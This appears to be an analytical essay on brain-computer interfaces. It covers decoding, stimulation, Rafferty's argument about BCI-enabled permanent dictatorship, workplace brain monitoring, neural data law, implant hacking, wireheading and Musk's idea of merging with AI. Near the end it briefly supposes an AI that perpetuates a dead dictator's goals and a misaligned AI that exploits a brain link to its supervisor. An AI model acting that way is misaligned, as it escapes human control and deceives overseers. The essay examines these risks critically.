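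Existing implants are also poorly suited to surveillance because they record the brain's last step before speech. *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* distinguishes decoders that read this step, the commands to the mouth and throat, from those that read meaning. The commands are weak unless someone is trying to speak, so such a decoder would pick up little from an official who dislikes the leader but isn't putting it into words.

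### Reading from outside the skull

Three main methods record brain activity without surgery. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp and can fit in a headset. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic field, usually in a shielded room. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow, which responds to brain activity over several seconds, so a single image mixes the brain's responses to many words.

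*Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that decodes meaning instead of sounds. Three people each listened to 16 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. For each person, the researchers built a model that predicts the brain activity a phrase will cause. To decode a new scan, the system uses a language model to propose phrases and keeps those whose predicted activity best matches the scan.

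The decoder's text closely matched the intended meaning about half the time, according to UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023). When a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet". By the usual measure, 92–94% of the words were wrong, but Matuschak notes that this measure is misleading for a system meant to capture the gist. The decoder also confuses pronouns. Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people's thoughts using brain scans* quotes the study's senior researcher, Alexander Huth, as telling reporters, "It doesn't know who is doing what to whom."

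Tang and colleagues' full transcripts are less impressive than the famous example, which comes from only one of the three participants. At about the same point in the story, the decoded text for another participant was about calling a cab. When the narrator lit a cigarette, one participant's decoded text mentioned a puff of smoke from a pipe, and another's described a needle filling with blood. An interrogator who didn't already know the story couldn't tell which version to believe.

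The decoder also needed the person's cooperation. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) explains that one person's decoder didn't work on anyone else, and that people could defeat their own by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. The first of these protections has since weakened. In 2025 Tang and Huth cut the training time for a new person to about an hour by adapting decoders they had built for other people. *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping* (2026) reports decoding imagined words at better than chance in people whose data wasn't used in training. But participants in such studies must still avoid moving and follow instructions, and there is no sign yet of a way to stop people from blocking a decoder by thinking about something else.

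Decoding is more accurate when people are also moving. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), volunteers typed sentences while researchers recorded their brain activity. The decoder got 32% of characters wrong on average with MEG, and 19% for the best participant. It got 67% wrong with EEG, which, unlike MEG, fits in a cheap headset.

Decoders can sometimes score well without using brain activity, because the way researchers cut up a recording can reveal when each word or keystroke happened. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) checked the typing system for this by replacing the brain signals with artificial ones cut up in the same way. Accuracy fell from 37% to 6.5%, close to the 3.45% expected from guessing, so the system does rely on brain activity. But like a speech implant, it decodes people's actions more than their opinions.

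*Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* reports 20% accuracy for non-invasive decoding of words that people heard or read, with a vocabulary of 50 words, compared with 39.5% for an implant in an earlier study. Imagined words are harder to decode because the signals are weaker. In *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG*, Maghsoudi, Kankanala and Shamma (2026) found that the best results for imagined speech relied more heavily on the language model. Fluent text is poor evidence of what somebody thought, because the fluency may come from the language model.

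*Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) warns against confusing three achievements that can each produce text: picking the right answer from a list, transcribing exact words and reconstructing a meaning. For example, Tang and colleagues could tell which of five short stories a person was imagining, but this is much easier than finding out what someone is thinking without a list of options.

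A device can also be intrusive without decoding any words. *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* separates decoding thoughts from inferring traits and states, such as fatigue, attention or the risk of an illness. Some consumer EEG headsets are already designed to infer how focused their wearers are. Inferring a person's state is a more realistic basis for the scene in which an officer looks at the leader's portrait, but a strong reaction wouldn't show whether the officer felt hatred, fear or admiration.

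### What stimulation can change

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places a thin wire with several electrodes deep in the brain and connects it to a pulse generator, usually under the skin of the chest. Mavrych and colleagues list approved uses for Parkinson's disease, essential tremor, dystonia (involuntary muscle contractions), epilepsy and obsessive-compulsive disorder. In one five-year study of people with dystonia of the neck, symptoms improved by about 57%.

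The approval for obsessive-compulsive disorder is the most relevant to the dictatorship story, because it shows that electrical current in the right part of the brain can weaken a compulsion. Doctors use this treatment only for people whom other treatments haven't helped. Early studies of stimulation for depression reported better moods, but all the participants knew they were getting it, and Mavrych and colleagues say trials with a placebo are still necessary. Poorly tuned stimulation for movement disorders can also change mood and thinking as a side effect, according to *Superintelligence, Superintimate*.

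Some newer stimulators also record brain activity. In Parkinson's disease, a brain rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles a second gets stronger as movement gets worse, and an adaptive stimulator adjusts its current in response. The implants in the dictatorship story work in the same kind of loop. But the adaptive stimulator relies on a single well-understood rhythm, and no comparable rhythm is known for disloyalty.

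Stimulation can also create simple sensations. Current in the brain's touch area can make people feel stable, precisely located touches, which helps them handle objects with a robotic arm. Inserting a belief, such as that a leader is honest, is a different kind of task, because the belief probably depends on memories and associations spread across much of the brain in a pattern that differs from person to person. Nobody knows which connections to change, and no existing device could change only those, since an electrode affects many thousands of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons at once.

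Stimulation might still change beliefs indirectly, but whoever controls it can't choose which conclusions the person reaches. For example, someone whose depression lifts may think better of their prospects, and perhaps of their government.

### Who has implants

Neuralink had more than 30 participants by November 2026, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. The company hasn't said how many people will take part or how long the trial will run. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active studies of speech and of controlling computers and robotic arms, and a planned study aimed at giving blind people some vision. Vance's *The Merge* describes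 Musk's ambition to go beyond medicine and merge people with machines.

Other companies are trying to avoid putting electrodes into brain tissue. In 2025 the FDA cleared Precision Neuroscience's thin film of electrodes, which lies on the brain's surface, for up to 30 days of use. Synchron mounts its electrodes on a stent, a small mesh tube, and threads it through a vein. Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, is at a much earlier stage and hopes to use ultrasound.

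According to a 2024 paper from the Council of the European Union, the United States led in brain-computer interfaces and China was preparing for large-scale industrial development. In a 2025 plan, the Chinese government set targets of major technical breakthroughs by 2027 and two or three world-leading companies by 2030.

Brain implants have been used on a far smaller scale than the dictatorship scenario would require. Giving a million officials implants would take more than 30,000 times as many operations as Neuralink's participants have had. Deep brain stimulation has reached only a few hundred thousand people in over 30 years.

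| What the scenarios need | What exists in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Turn intended speech into text | Over 99% of words right for one man copying sentences | Equal accuracy in daily life, and proof in many more people |
| Transcribe private thoughts | Silent counting, memorised directions and imagined sentences, with many errors | Intelligible decoding of free thought |
| Read people who resist | fMRI decoding that people can defeat by thinking of something else | A method that works without cooperation |
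| Detect disloyalty | Rough estimates of states such as attention and fatigue | A signal specific to political attitudes |
| Change mood or motivation | Relief of compulsions in some patients; experimental treatment of depression | Reliable control of emotions in healthy people |
| Insert a chosen belief | Nothing | Knowledge of how brains store beliefs, and a device that could change them |
| Detect a reaction and correct it | Adaptive stimulators that respond to a Parkinson's rhythm | The same loop for thoughts or loyalties |
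| Monitor people without surgery | EEG that gets two thirds of typed characters wrong | A portable device with a much clearer signal |
| Equip millions of people | More than 30 Neuralink participants | Surgeons, factories and implants that need little upkeep |

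## Whether brain-computer interfaces could make a dictatorship permanent

No existing implant could prop up a dictatorship, but a much better one might remove some of the causes that have brought dictatorships down.

### Why dictatorships end

Dictators mostly lose power to people who work for them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 68% of them, popular uprisings 11% and foreign intervention 5%. But an insider who removes a dictator often becomes the next one, so these figures are better evidence of how rulers fall than of how dictatorships end.

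The economist Bryan Caplan explains in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that totalitarian governments try to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers, and use terror because people don't want to change. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he points out that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people resume fairly normal lives after Mao.

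Caplan thinks succession is a dictatorship's main weakness. A regime with free and prosperous rivals has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, but what those leaders learn may destroy their faith in the system. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, had travelled in Western Europe and Canada before he came to lead the Soviet Union. Caplan therefore warns that in technology "the great danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession". In politics, he fears a world government, which would have no rivals to be compared with. North Korea has already managed two successions without liberalising, so the problem can be solved even now.

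A permanent dictatorship leaves people almost no chance of ever regaining control of their future. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* draws on Ord, who counts such a regime as an existential catastrophe even if it doesn't last millions of years and there is a slight chance of escape. If humanity still had all its opportunities when the regime ended, the period would have been a dark age rather than an existential catastrophe. The regime would also have to control most of the world, since a dictatorship in one country leaves people elsewhere free.

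Caplan, writing on Econlib (2008), guessed there was a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, also a rough guess.

### Rafferty's argument

Rafferty (2021) argues that BCIs would make such a regime much more likely. The argument has six steps:

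1. Medical benefits and commercial competition make advanced BCIs cheap and common.
2. Governments force people to use them, or take over devices that people chose to have.
3. Decoding reveals disloyal thoughts before anyone acts on them.
4. Stimulation punishes those thoughts, or prevents them by making people feel loyal.
5. Revolts and coups therefore stop, and nuclear weapons deter foreign enemies.
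6. Democracies still collapse occasionally, but dictatorships no longer do, so eventually every country is a dictatorship.

Caplan had mentioned brain scanning as a help to dictators. Rafferty adds brain stimulation, and argues that a regime using it could be stable without ruling the whole world, because life elsewhere could no longer tempt its citizens.

In a 2020 version of the argument, Rafferty multiplied five probabilities to estimate the existential risk over the next century. The journal version leaves out these probabilities.

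| Step | Cautious estimate | Higher estimate | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced BCIs become common | 70% | 85% | Surveys of researchers; BCIs should be easier to build than human-level AI |
| A government uses them to control much of its population | 30% | 70% | Rulers would benefit, and over half of countries are not full democracies |
| Such regimes come to dominate the world | 5% | 10% | One could dominate economically, or democracies could fail one by one |
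| They reach almost everyone | 90% | 95% | Dominant states could absorb the rest |
| They last until humanity ends | 90% | 95% | Nobody could organise resistance |
| All five | 0.85% | 5.4% | |

Rafferty spreads Caplan's 5% evenly over ten centuries, which gives 0.5% per century, and concludes that the risk would nearly double even on the cautious estimate. This calculation probably counts some of the risk twice, because Caplan's figure was meant to account for everything he knew, including brain scanning.

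The first probability looks too high. It relies partly on a survey from around 2010 in which 86% of BCI researchers expected products for healthy people within ten years. The products that arrived are headsets that can't do anything the argument requires. AI has also advanced much faster than BCIs since 2020, so it's hard to maintain that mind-reading and mind control are the easier problem. Lowering the first probability to 10% and keeping the others the same reduces the cautious total to 0.12%.

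The sixth step depends on dictatorships never ending. Suppose each democracy has a 0.5% chance per year of becoming a dictatorship, and each dictatorship has a 2% chance per year of becoming a democracy. In the long run, about 80% of countries will be democracies. If BCIs cut a dictatorship's chance of becoming a democracy to zero, every democracy eventually becomes a dictatorship, although 61% would still survive the first century. If BCIs only cut that chance to 0.1%, about 17% of countries will be democracies in the long run.

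Free countries could also use the technology to protect themselves. If BCIs could reliably reveal intentions, generals could prove that they weren't planning a coup, and governments could prove that they were keeping a treaty. If this cut a democracy's yearly risk of collapse to 0.05%, the long-run share of democracies would be 67%, even if dictatorships lasted a thousand years on average. Rafferty's conclusion depends largely on the assumption that only dictatorships benefit.

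### Would people accept the devices?

Few healthy people are likely to want brain surgery, and forcing it on a whole population would provoke the resistance that the implants were supposed to prevent. But judging by Svolik's figures, a ruler might need to put implants only in the elite. Fifty surgeons, each doing 200 operations a year, could give implants to 10,000 officers and officials in a year.

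But those officers command the army, and they would have to accept the implants while they could still rebel. A ruler who can send every general for brain surgery already has very firm control, so implants seem more likely to entrench a strong regime than to save a weak one. A patient ruler could avoid a confrontation by making implants a condition of promotion. Each officer would then face a decision about their own career, and they would never all have a reason to resist at the same time.

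Governments might also exploit devices that people already use. Companies have good commercial reasons to store brain data, and Rafferty points out that even democratic governments often demand data from technology companies. For now, governments would have to rely on headsets, which record much weaker signals than implants and mostly can't stimulate the brain.

### Brain monitoring at work and in schools

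Employers already monitor brain activity, mainly to detect tiredness. SmartCap, an Australian company, puts sensors in hard hats and caps. More than 5,000 companies in industries such as mining and trucking were using its products, according to a 2023 book by the law professor Nita Farahany, cited in *Your Brain Clocks In* (Gelman, 2026).

The most ambitious claims come from China. The South China Morning Post's *‘Forget the Facebook leak’* (2018) reported that factory workers in Hangzhou wore caps that recorded their brainwaves, which software checked for signs of anxiety, depression or rage. If the software raised an alarm, a manager might send the worker home or move them to a less critical job. A state-funded project had put the technology into more than a dozen factories and businesses. Its researchers said the armed forces used it too but gave no details. Another company said train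 drivers on the Beijing–Shanghai line wore its sensors. It claimed the sensors detected fatigue and loss of attention with over 90% accuracy.

An official at a power company with about 40,000 employees said the programme had raised profits by 2 billion yuan, or $315 million, in roughly four years, but he refused to explain how. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate the effect of the caps from changes in electricity demand or prices. MIT Technology Review thought the caps probably didn't work. According to Sapien Labs, which studies EEG, outside experts objected that the dry electrodes are poor, that muscle activity contaminates the signal, and that nobody had convincingly shown that EEG can identify emotions or concentration. Detecting a driver's opinion of the government is also much harder than detecting drowsiness.

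In a trial at a primary school in Jinhua, China, pupils wore headbands that were supposed to measure attention, and the readings went to the school's computer system. Parents worried about privacy and feared that the device could control their children, according to The Irish Times' *Chinese primary school halts trial of device that monitors pupils’ brainwaves*. *School stops using brain monitors for students* (Ma, 2019) reported that local authorities stopped the trial. The South China Morning Post noted that sweat and movement can cause false readings outside a clinic.

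The manufacturer, BrainCo, had a base in Boston and said it had tried the headband on more than 10,000 Chinese students in three weeks, according to Rappler. Hunterbrook Media's *BrainCo* later reported that the Chinese government had funded the company and that the company had collected brain data from schoolchildren and American Olympic athletes. Even a voluntary product can therefore collect brain data that a government could obtain, though nobody has shown that such data reveals political opinions.

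The parents in Jinhua got the headbands withdrawn, but the factory workers apparently got used to their caps. A researcher on the state-funded project said the workers were afraid at first because they "thought we could read their mind". People may more easily accept a monitoring device that looks like a safety helmet than an unfamiliar one on a child's head.

### Reading people who resist

Today's decoders of continuous thought fail if people think about something else. Rafferty expects future devices to detect deception and even attitudes that people don't know they have, and cites an experiment in which a consumer headset picked up signs that people recognised faces they couldn't consciously remember. An interrogator might use this to find out whether a prisoner has met a particular dissident. But recognising the dissident's face isn't evidence of disloyalty, since the police would also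 recognise it.

If few people are disloyal, even an accurate loyalty test can flag mostly loyal people. Suppose a ruler screens a million officials, 1% of whom are disloyal, with a test that catches 90% of the disloyal and wrongly flags 10% of the loyal. It would flag 9,000 disloyal officials and 99,000 loyal ones. Punishing them all would remove about a tenth of the civil service and give the remaining officials a reason to want the ruler replaced.

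A cap that reads minds inaccurately could still help a dictator if officials believed it worked. They might avoid dangerous thoughts, or confess when questioned, as people sometimes do during lie-detector tests. The effect would weaken once enough of them had complained or plotted without getting caught.

Stimulation has a similar problem, because punishing a thought requires detecting it first. People might also learn to think about dissent in ways the decoder misses. A regime could do without detection by making everyone calmer or more passive all the time, but its generals and engineers would then be passive too, which would be a serious disadvantage against rivals whose generals and engineers were not.

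### What would BCIs add to phones and cameras?

A government can already learn a lot from people's messages, movements and purchases, and language models let it analyse far more of this data than human censors could. Conspirators usually have to communicate, so a state that monitors every phone and room can catch many of them without access to their thoughts.

Knowing about dissent also doesn't guarantee that a regime survives. In 1989 the East German security service, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and around 180,000 informants, which together made one for every sixty people in the country. The Stasi knew that people were unhappy, but the government still fell after the Soviet Union made clear that its troops wouldn't intervene and local officials decided not to shoot at huge crowds. Decoding brain activity wouldn't have helped the government much. Reliably controlling the officials'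 emotions might have, but that part of the technology is the furthest from existing.

BCIs would help a dictatorship most by exposing people who hide their opinions from everyone. A party official who wants reform can keep quiet for thirty years, rise to the top and then change the system without ever having joined a conspiracy. A device that could identify such people would address the weakness that worried Caplan. But it would have to keep monitoring officials after their promotion, because leaders can also change their minds in office.

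### Who controls the controls?

A ruler who used brain implants to monitor loyalty would depend on the people running the system, just as rulers who automate their bureaucracies depend on a few engineers. These operators could hide their friends' disloyalty, falsely report their enemies as disloyal, or change how the system measures loyalty. If the operators had implants too, the ruler would depend on whoever monitored them.

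Succession makes it harder for a dictatorship to become permanent. Rafferty suggests that dictators might use brain implants to slightly reprogram their heirs and prevent betrayal. When the old ruler dies, an heir who gets the controls can switch off the implant and reform the country. If the implant's operators keep the controls, they become the real rulers and need successors of their own.

A ruler could try to escape this by leaving an AI in charge. 80,000 Hours is also concerned that AI could make totalitarianism more robust. Its updated profile describes an AI that keeps pursuing a dictator's goals after the dictator dies, with error-correction methods to stop those goals from changing. Such an AI would make the regime permanent, so the regime may not need implants. If AI had also replaced soldiers and officials, what people thought would matter much less. BCIs therefore seem most useful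 to a dictatorship that can build extremely advanced implants but still needs human labour. Since AI is advancing much faster than BCIs, such a dictatorship may never exist.

The defences Rafferty considers include banning non-medical BCIs and steering companies towards devices that can only read brain activity, but neither of these looks reliable. BCIs don't need a rare material such as enriched uranium, so it would be hard to keep them from dictators, and governments often suspend inconvenient laws in a crisis. Rafferty also suggests that cyberattacks or electromagnetic pulses, which damage electronics, could free people by disabling their implants. But a pulse would also damage hospitals and power supplies, and a nuclear-armed dictatorship might treat either kind of attack as an act of war.

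### Which laws would bind a government?

In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete the brain data it had stored from a headset bought by Guido Girardi, a former senator who championed the amendment. The case shows that a citizen can enforce such a right against a foreign company. The constitution also binds the Chilean state, but only as long as independent courts can enforce it.

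Police in India used EEG tests to look for signs that suspects remembered a crime, and in 2008 a court in Pune convicted a woman of murder partly on that basis. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that forcing people to take such tests violated their constitutional rights. Because the ruling limits the state itself, it is closer to the protection a citizen would need against a dictator than any rule about how companies store data.

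American laws mostly concern companies. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Solove (2026) notes in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* that most state laws simply treat neural data as another type of "sensitive data", and considers this insufficient. The country has no comprehensive federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data (Antonopoulos, *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*).

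California has gone further on workplaces, where companies and unions have competed to shape the rules, according to *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (Johnson, 2026). In August 2026 its legislature passed a bill forbidding employers from using AI surveillance tools that can collect neural data or infer workers' emotions. Gelman reports a penalty of up to $500 per violation, and workers could also sue. By November, Morrison & Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* described the state as breaking new ground.

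The European Union's AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions at work and in schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. It doesn't cover systems used only for military or national security purposes, and a would-be dictator could exploit that exemption. The Russian radio station Govorit Moskva reports that a leaked draft from the European Commission would loosen the rules for employers by letting them use neural data under certain conditions, for example to track fatigue, concentration or stress. The Commission could still change the draft before its planned publication on 15 December.

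International bodies have mostly offered advice. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on neurotechnology that calls for explicit consent and warns against using brain data to monitor employees' productivity. The European Commission's ethics advisers published *Governing neuro-AI* in September 2026, and the OECD published a paper on managing brain data in October, which LaCasse describes in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*. A UN report the same month warned that signals from a gaming headset could one day be used as evidence against the headset's owner in court, according to dpa-AFX's *As Brain Data Could Be Used In Court, UN Calls For Limits* (2026).

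The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty, already protects freedom of thought and doesn't let governments suspend it even in an emergency. China has signed the covenant but never ratified it, and North Korea joined in 1981.

Laws passed before a dictator takes power can still help. If they require headsets and implants to keep recordings on the device and to let users physically disconnect them, a later government would inherit no central store of brain data and no easy way to control the devices. It would have to build both while people could still object.

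## Hacked implants, addictive stimulation and merging with AI

Brain implants could also do harm without a dictator if hackers took control of them or people used them to give themselves endless pleasure. Elon Musk instead sees them as protection because he thinks they could let people keep up with AI.

### Taking over implants

Doctors adjust deep brain stimulators by radio, so an attacker might be able to adjust them too. In *Brainjacking* (2016), Pycroft, Boccard and colleagues used the term for unauthorised control of a brain implant. An attacker who knew nothing about the patient could switch off the stimulation, drain the battery or, after getting around the safety limits, damage brain tissue. One who knew the patient's condition might worsen their movement, cause pain or weaken their self-control. In a few patients, doctors have linked particular electrodes to mania and compulsive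 gambling. Pycroft and colleagues thought such attacks were unlikely to kill anyone directly and called the overall risk small but real.

No attack on a patient's brain implant is publicly known, but researchers keep finding weaknesses. One team could hack a real stimulator's unprotected signals with off-the-shelf equipment, according to The Register's *Surprise! Wireless brain implants are insecure* (2018). In August 2026 the US government's vulnerability database (NVD) listed a brain-stimulation device with a hidden login that is the same on every unit. Anyone within Bluetooth range could use it to change the stimulation, according to *CVE-2026-18164 Detail* (2026).

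Headsets that only record brain activity can be attacked too. *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes 17 new kinds of attack. In one demonstration, the researchers took about eight seconds to hijack a game in which players use brain signals to steer a cursor, a wheelchair and a robotic arm. One method was to record a player's real signals and replay them. Language models now supply the neuroscience that an attacker once had to learn. These attacks change what the computer does, so they could crash a wheelchair but couldn't alter anyone's mood.

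Turchin and Denkenberger point out that the harm from a computer virus depends on how many machines it reaches and how much damage each can do. Only a few hundred thousand people have ever had deep brain stimulators. Even if an attack killed all of them, the death toll would fall short of the several million in the lowest definition of a global catastrophe. Harming 10% of the world's population through implants would require about 800 million users.

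Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, worry that if millions of people use the same standard device, a single flaw could affect all of them at once. They add that an attack could paralyse power grids or other infrastructure by incapacitating the people who run them. Such an attack would need far fewer victims, but it would work only if implants became common in those jobs.

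The attacker also has to reach the users. An attacker who exploited a Bluetooth flaw by spending ten minutes near each user would need almost four years without a break to reach 200,000 of them. If the implants were connected to the internet, or the attacker could tamper with a software update, all 200,000 could be affected within an hour. The number of connected users is therefore a better measure of the danger than the number of implants.

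Schroder and colleagues want manufacturers to offer wireless updates for implants, because fixing a flaw could otherwise require surgery. But Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) note in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* that any system for repairing implants remotely gives attackers another way in. Schroder and colleagues also recommend encryption, checks that an update is genuine, separate logins for reading data and changing settings, and a way for patients to turn off the wireless link. Sending each update to a few users first would also help. Security may not get much attention during trials, since most of the ethics boards that review them have no cybersecurity experts, according to *Mind the gap*.

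An AI might be good at finding such flaws, but it would struggle to use them to control people. In *Aren't you worried about mind control?*, the neural engineer Kozai (2026) compares stimulation to putting a charge on all the wires in an office building. Everyone notices that something has happened, but nobody gets a message they can use. Making one electrode produce an artificial buzzing in one finger can take months.

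Bagley and colleagues reply that an attacker might not need precision, because changing someone's alertness or emotions can change how they judge risks. A hijacker might therefore make a general reckless without being able to choose the general's orders. Pycroft and colleagues describe a more controlled method, using stimulation to reward the victim for behaving in a certain way. This would require an electrode in a reward area of the brain, long-term access and constant surveillance of the victim. AI workers could make the surveillance much cheaper, but few patients have electrodes in such an area.

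### Could people become addicted to stimulation?

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. One rat pressed it more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. In a 1965 experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy, rats had an hour a day in which they could press one lever for food or another for stimulation, and some spent so much of it on stimulation that they began to starve. But when Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer gave rats access to food and stimulation all day, the rats kept eating and sleeping. The starving rats had too little time for both, which weakens the 1965 experiment as evidence that stimulation overrides every other need.

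A few people have behaved similarly. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath reported on a young man known as B-19, whose implant Heath was using to try to change his sexual orientation. B-19 pressed the button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers disconnected him. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an implant for chronic pain who stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial.

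It isn't clear how much these patients enjoyed the stimulation. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting something from liking it, and suspects that such electrodes mostly produced wanting. If so, a life of addictive stimulation would be bad even if pleasure were all that mattered.

Modern patients rarely have this experience, because most have electrodes in areas that control movement, and doctors limit how far patients can change the settings. Stimulating the nucleus accumbens, an area involved in reward, can cause intense happiness, but it has also caused fear and panic. In 2012 Matthis Synofzik and colleagues described a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who felt wonderful at a high setting but found it overwhelming and preferred a lower one. He later asked to be made a little happier than his treatment required, and his doctor refused. He recognised that the higher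 setting was too much, which B-19 apparently couldn't or wouldn't do.

The super-addictive drug imagined by Turchin and Denkenberger would come close to this kind of direct reward, which they call "wireheading". Wireheading would threaten civilisation only if most people took it up and then stopped doing whatever keeps society going. The need for surgery makes this unlikely. If every ten users persuaded two other people to get an implant, each new group would be a fifth the size of the last, and the habit would stop spreading after adding only a quarter to the original number of users. If a cheap headset could produce the same effect and every ten users persuaded twelve people, the number of users would keep growing until few willing people were left.

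Current drug use suggests that many people would not be willing to use a device for addictive brain stimulation. The United Nations estimates that about 6% of people aged 15 to 64 used an illegal drug in 2023. The comparison is imperfect, since a device that caused no overdoses or hangovers would put off fewer people and give governments less reason to ban it. But people would still see what happened to the first heavy users, and could regulate the device while most of the population didn't have one.

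AI labour would remove one natural limit on addictive stimulation. Today, if most people gave up work, society would soon be unable to make or repair the devices. If AI workers did everything, people could stay on stimulation indefinitely, and neither employers nor the state would lose much by letting them. Even then, a permanent catastrophe would require almost everyone to take part, including each new generation. The rat studies and the handful of human cases can't show that this would happen.

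### Would merging with AI protect people?

People often feel that they think faster than they can speak or type. Musk calls this the "bandwidth problem", according to a *Scientific American* article quoted in MindBlog's *The unbearable slowness of being* (2025). Neuralink's stated vision is to widen the link between people and machines and achieve "symbiosis" with AI. As a protection against AI, the idea depends on five premises:

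1. AI will become much more capable than people, and nobody will stop it.
2. People who can't keep up will lose control of their future.
3. The slow link between brains and computers is the main thing holding them back.
4. Implants can make that link many times faster.
5. In the combined system, the person's wishes will still decide what happens.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom disputed the third and fourth premises in *Superintelligence* (2014). The eye already sends the brain about ten million bits a second, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. The limit is how fast the brain can understand the data, which a faster connection wouldn't change. Each brain also stores concepts in its own pattern of connections, so brains have no common format for sharing them. Bostrom concluded that healthy people could get most of the benefits from a computer outside the body, without risking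 the infections and bleeding that brain surgery can cause.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the limit at about ten bits a second. An expert types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Moving the fingers doesn't seem to be what slows people down. One champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied it for about 5.5 seconds before his first move. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits in that time, or roughly 12 a second.

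The same method gives a rough comparison with AI. Suppose a commercial model writes 100 tokens a second, which is a realistic speed. That is 75 words, or 375 characters.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Speaking through an implant at 56 words a minute | about 5 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Speaking at a comfortable pace for listeners | 13 |
| Reading | 28–45 |
| One copy of the model writing | about 375 |
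| A thousand copies writing | about 375,000 |

To write as fast as one copy of an AI, a person would have to express thoughts almost 40 times as fast as an expert types. To follow what that copy wrote, they would have to read at least eight times as fast as people do now. These comparisons use bits, which measure the quantity of text and not its quality, but the premise that a faster link would let people keep up is also about quantity.

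The estimate of ten bits a second is disputed. Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, puts ordinary speech at about 40 bits a second in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that people might have a faster inner stream of plans that existing tests can't measure. But even at 100 bits a second, a person would be much slower than one copy of the model, and a thousand copies would still be thousands of times faster than the person.

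Such a large difference in speed also makes the fifth premise doubtful. Suppose the AI in a joint system makes 100 decisions a second and the person can check one every ten seconds. The person then checks one in a thousand, and probably relies on the AI to pick which one. People who insisted on checking more would lose out to rivals who didn't. A misaligned AI would be more dangerous in this arrangement, because it would have a direct connection to the brain of the person meant to supervise it.

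Defenders of merging can reply that the slower part of a system often controls the faster part. Ten bits are enough to choose between about a thousand options, and the owner of a large company can steer it with a few sentences a day. Musk makes a similar point about the brain. He thinks the cortex, though more intelligent, mostly serves older, simpler parts that produce emotions and drives. AI could be a further layer that serves both.

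This is a good reply to the worry about speed, but it weakens the case for the implant. If a few bits are enough to steer an AI, a person can type them. Control then depends on whether the AI obeys and reports honestly, and a faster link guarantees neither. The cortex also evolved in the same body as the emotions it serves and dies if that body dies, whereas a company trains the AI separately and can change it overnight.

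A better argument for the implant is that it might pick up reactions people don't put into words, such as a sense that something has gone wrong. An AI could then correct a mistake before its user could describe it. Jiang warns that such signals aren't decisions. The brain prepares words people choose not to say and actions they cancel, so users need to confirm what the decoder finds before it counts as their decision. The time this takes becomes the new bottleneck.

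The proposals for 2026 are much more modest than a merger. Jiang supports high-capacity implants for restoring speech, movement and the senses, and for treatments that adjust themselves. Angle wants them to give paralysed and blind people a richer experience than voice commands and spoken descriptions can, and hopes later to reach brain areas where a little data produces a vivid sensation. Neuralink's current trials are also medical. Tu (2026) explains in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* that there is still little evidence on long-term safety, because the patient groups are small and sometimes overlap. The lack of evidence would matter even more for healthy people, who have no illness that might justify the risk.

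### The implant that is always right

Suppose a woman has an implant that suggests what to eat, whom to hire and how to vote. She can refuse any suggestion, but for five years she has agreed with every one. It is unclear whether she is still making her own decisions.

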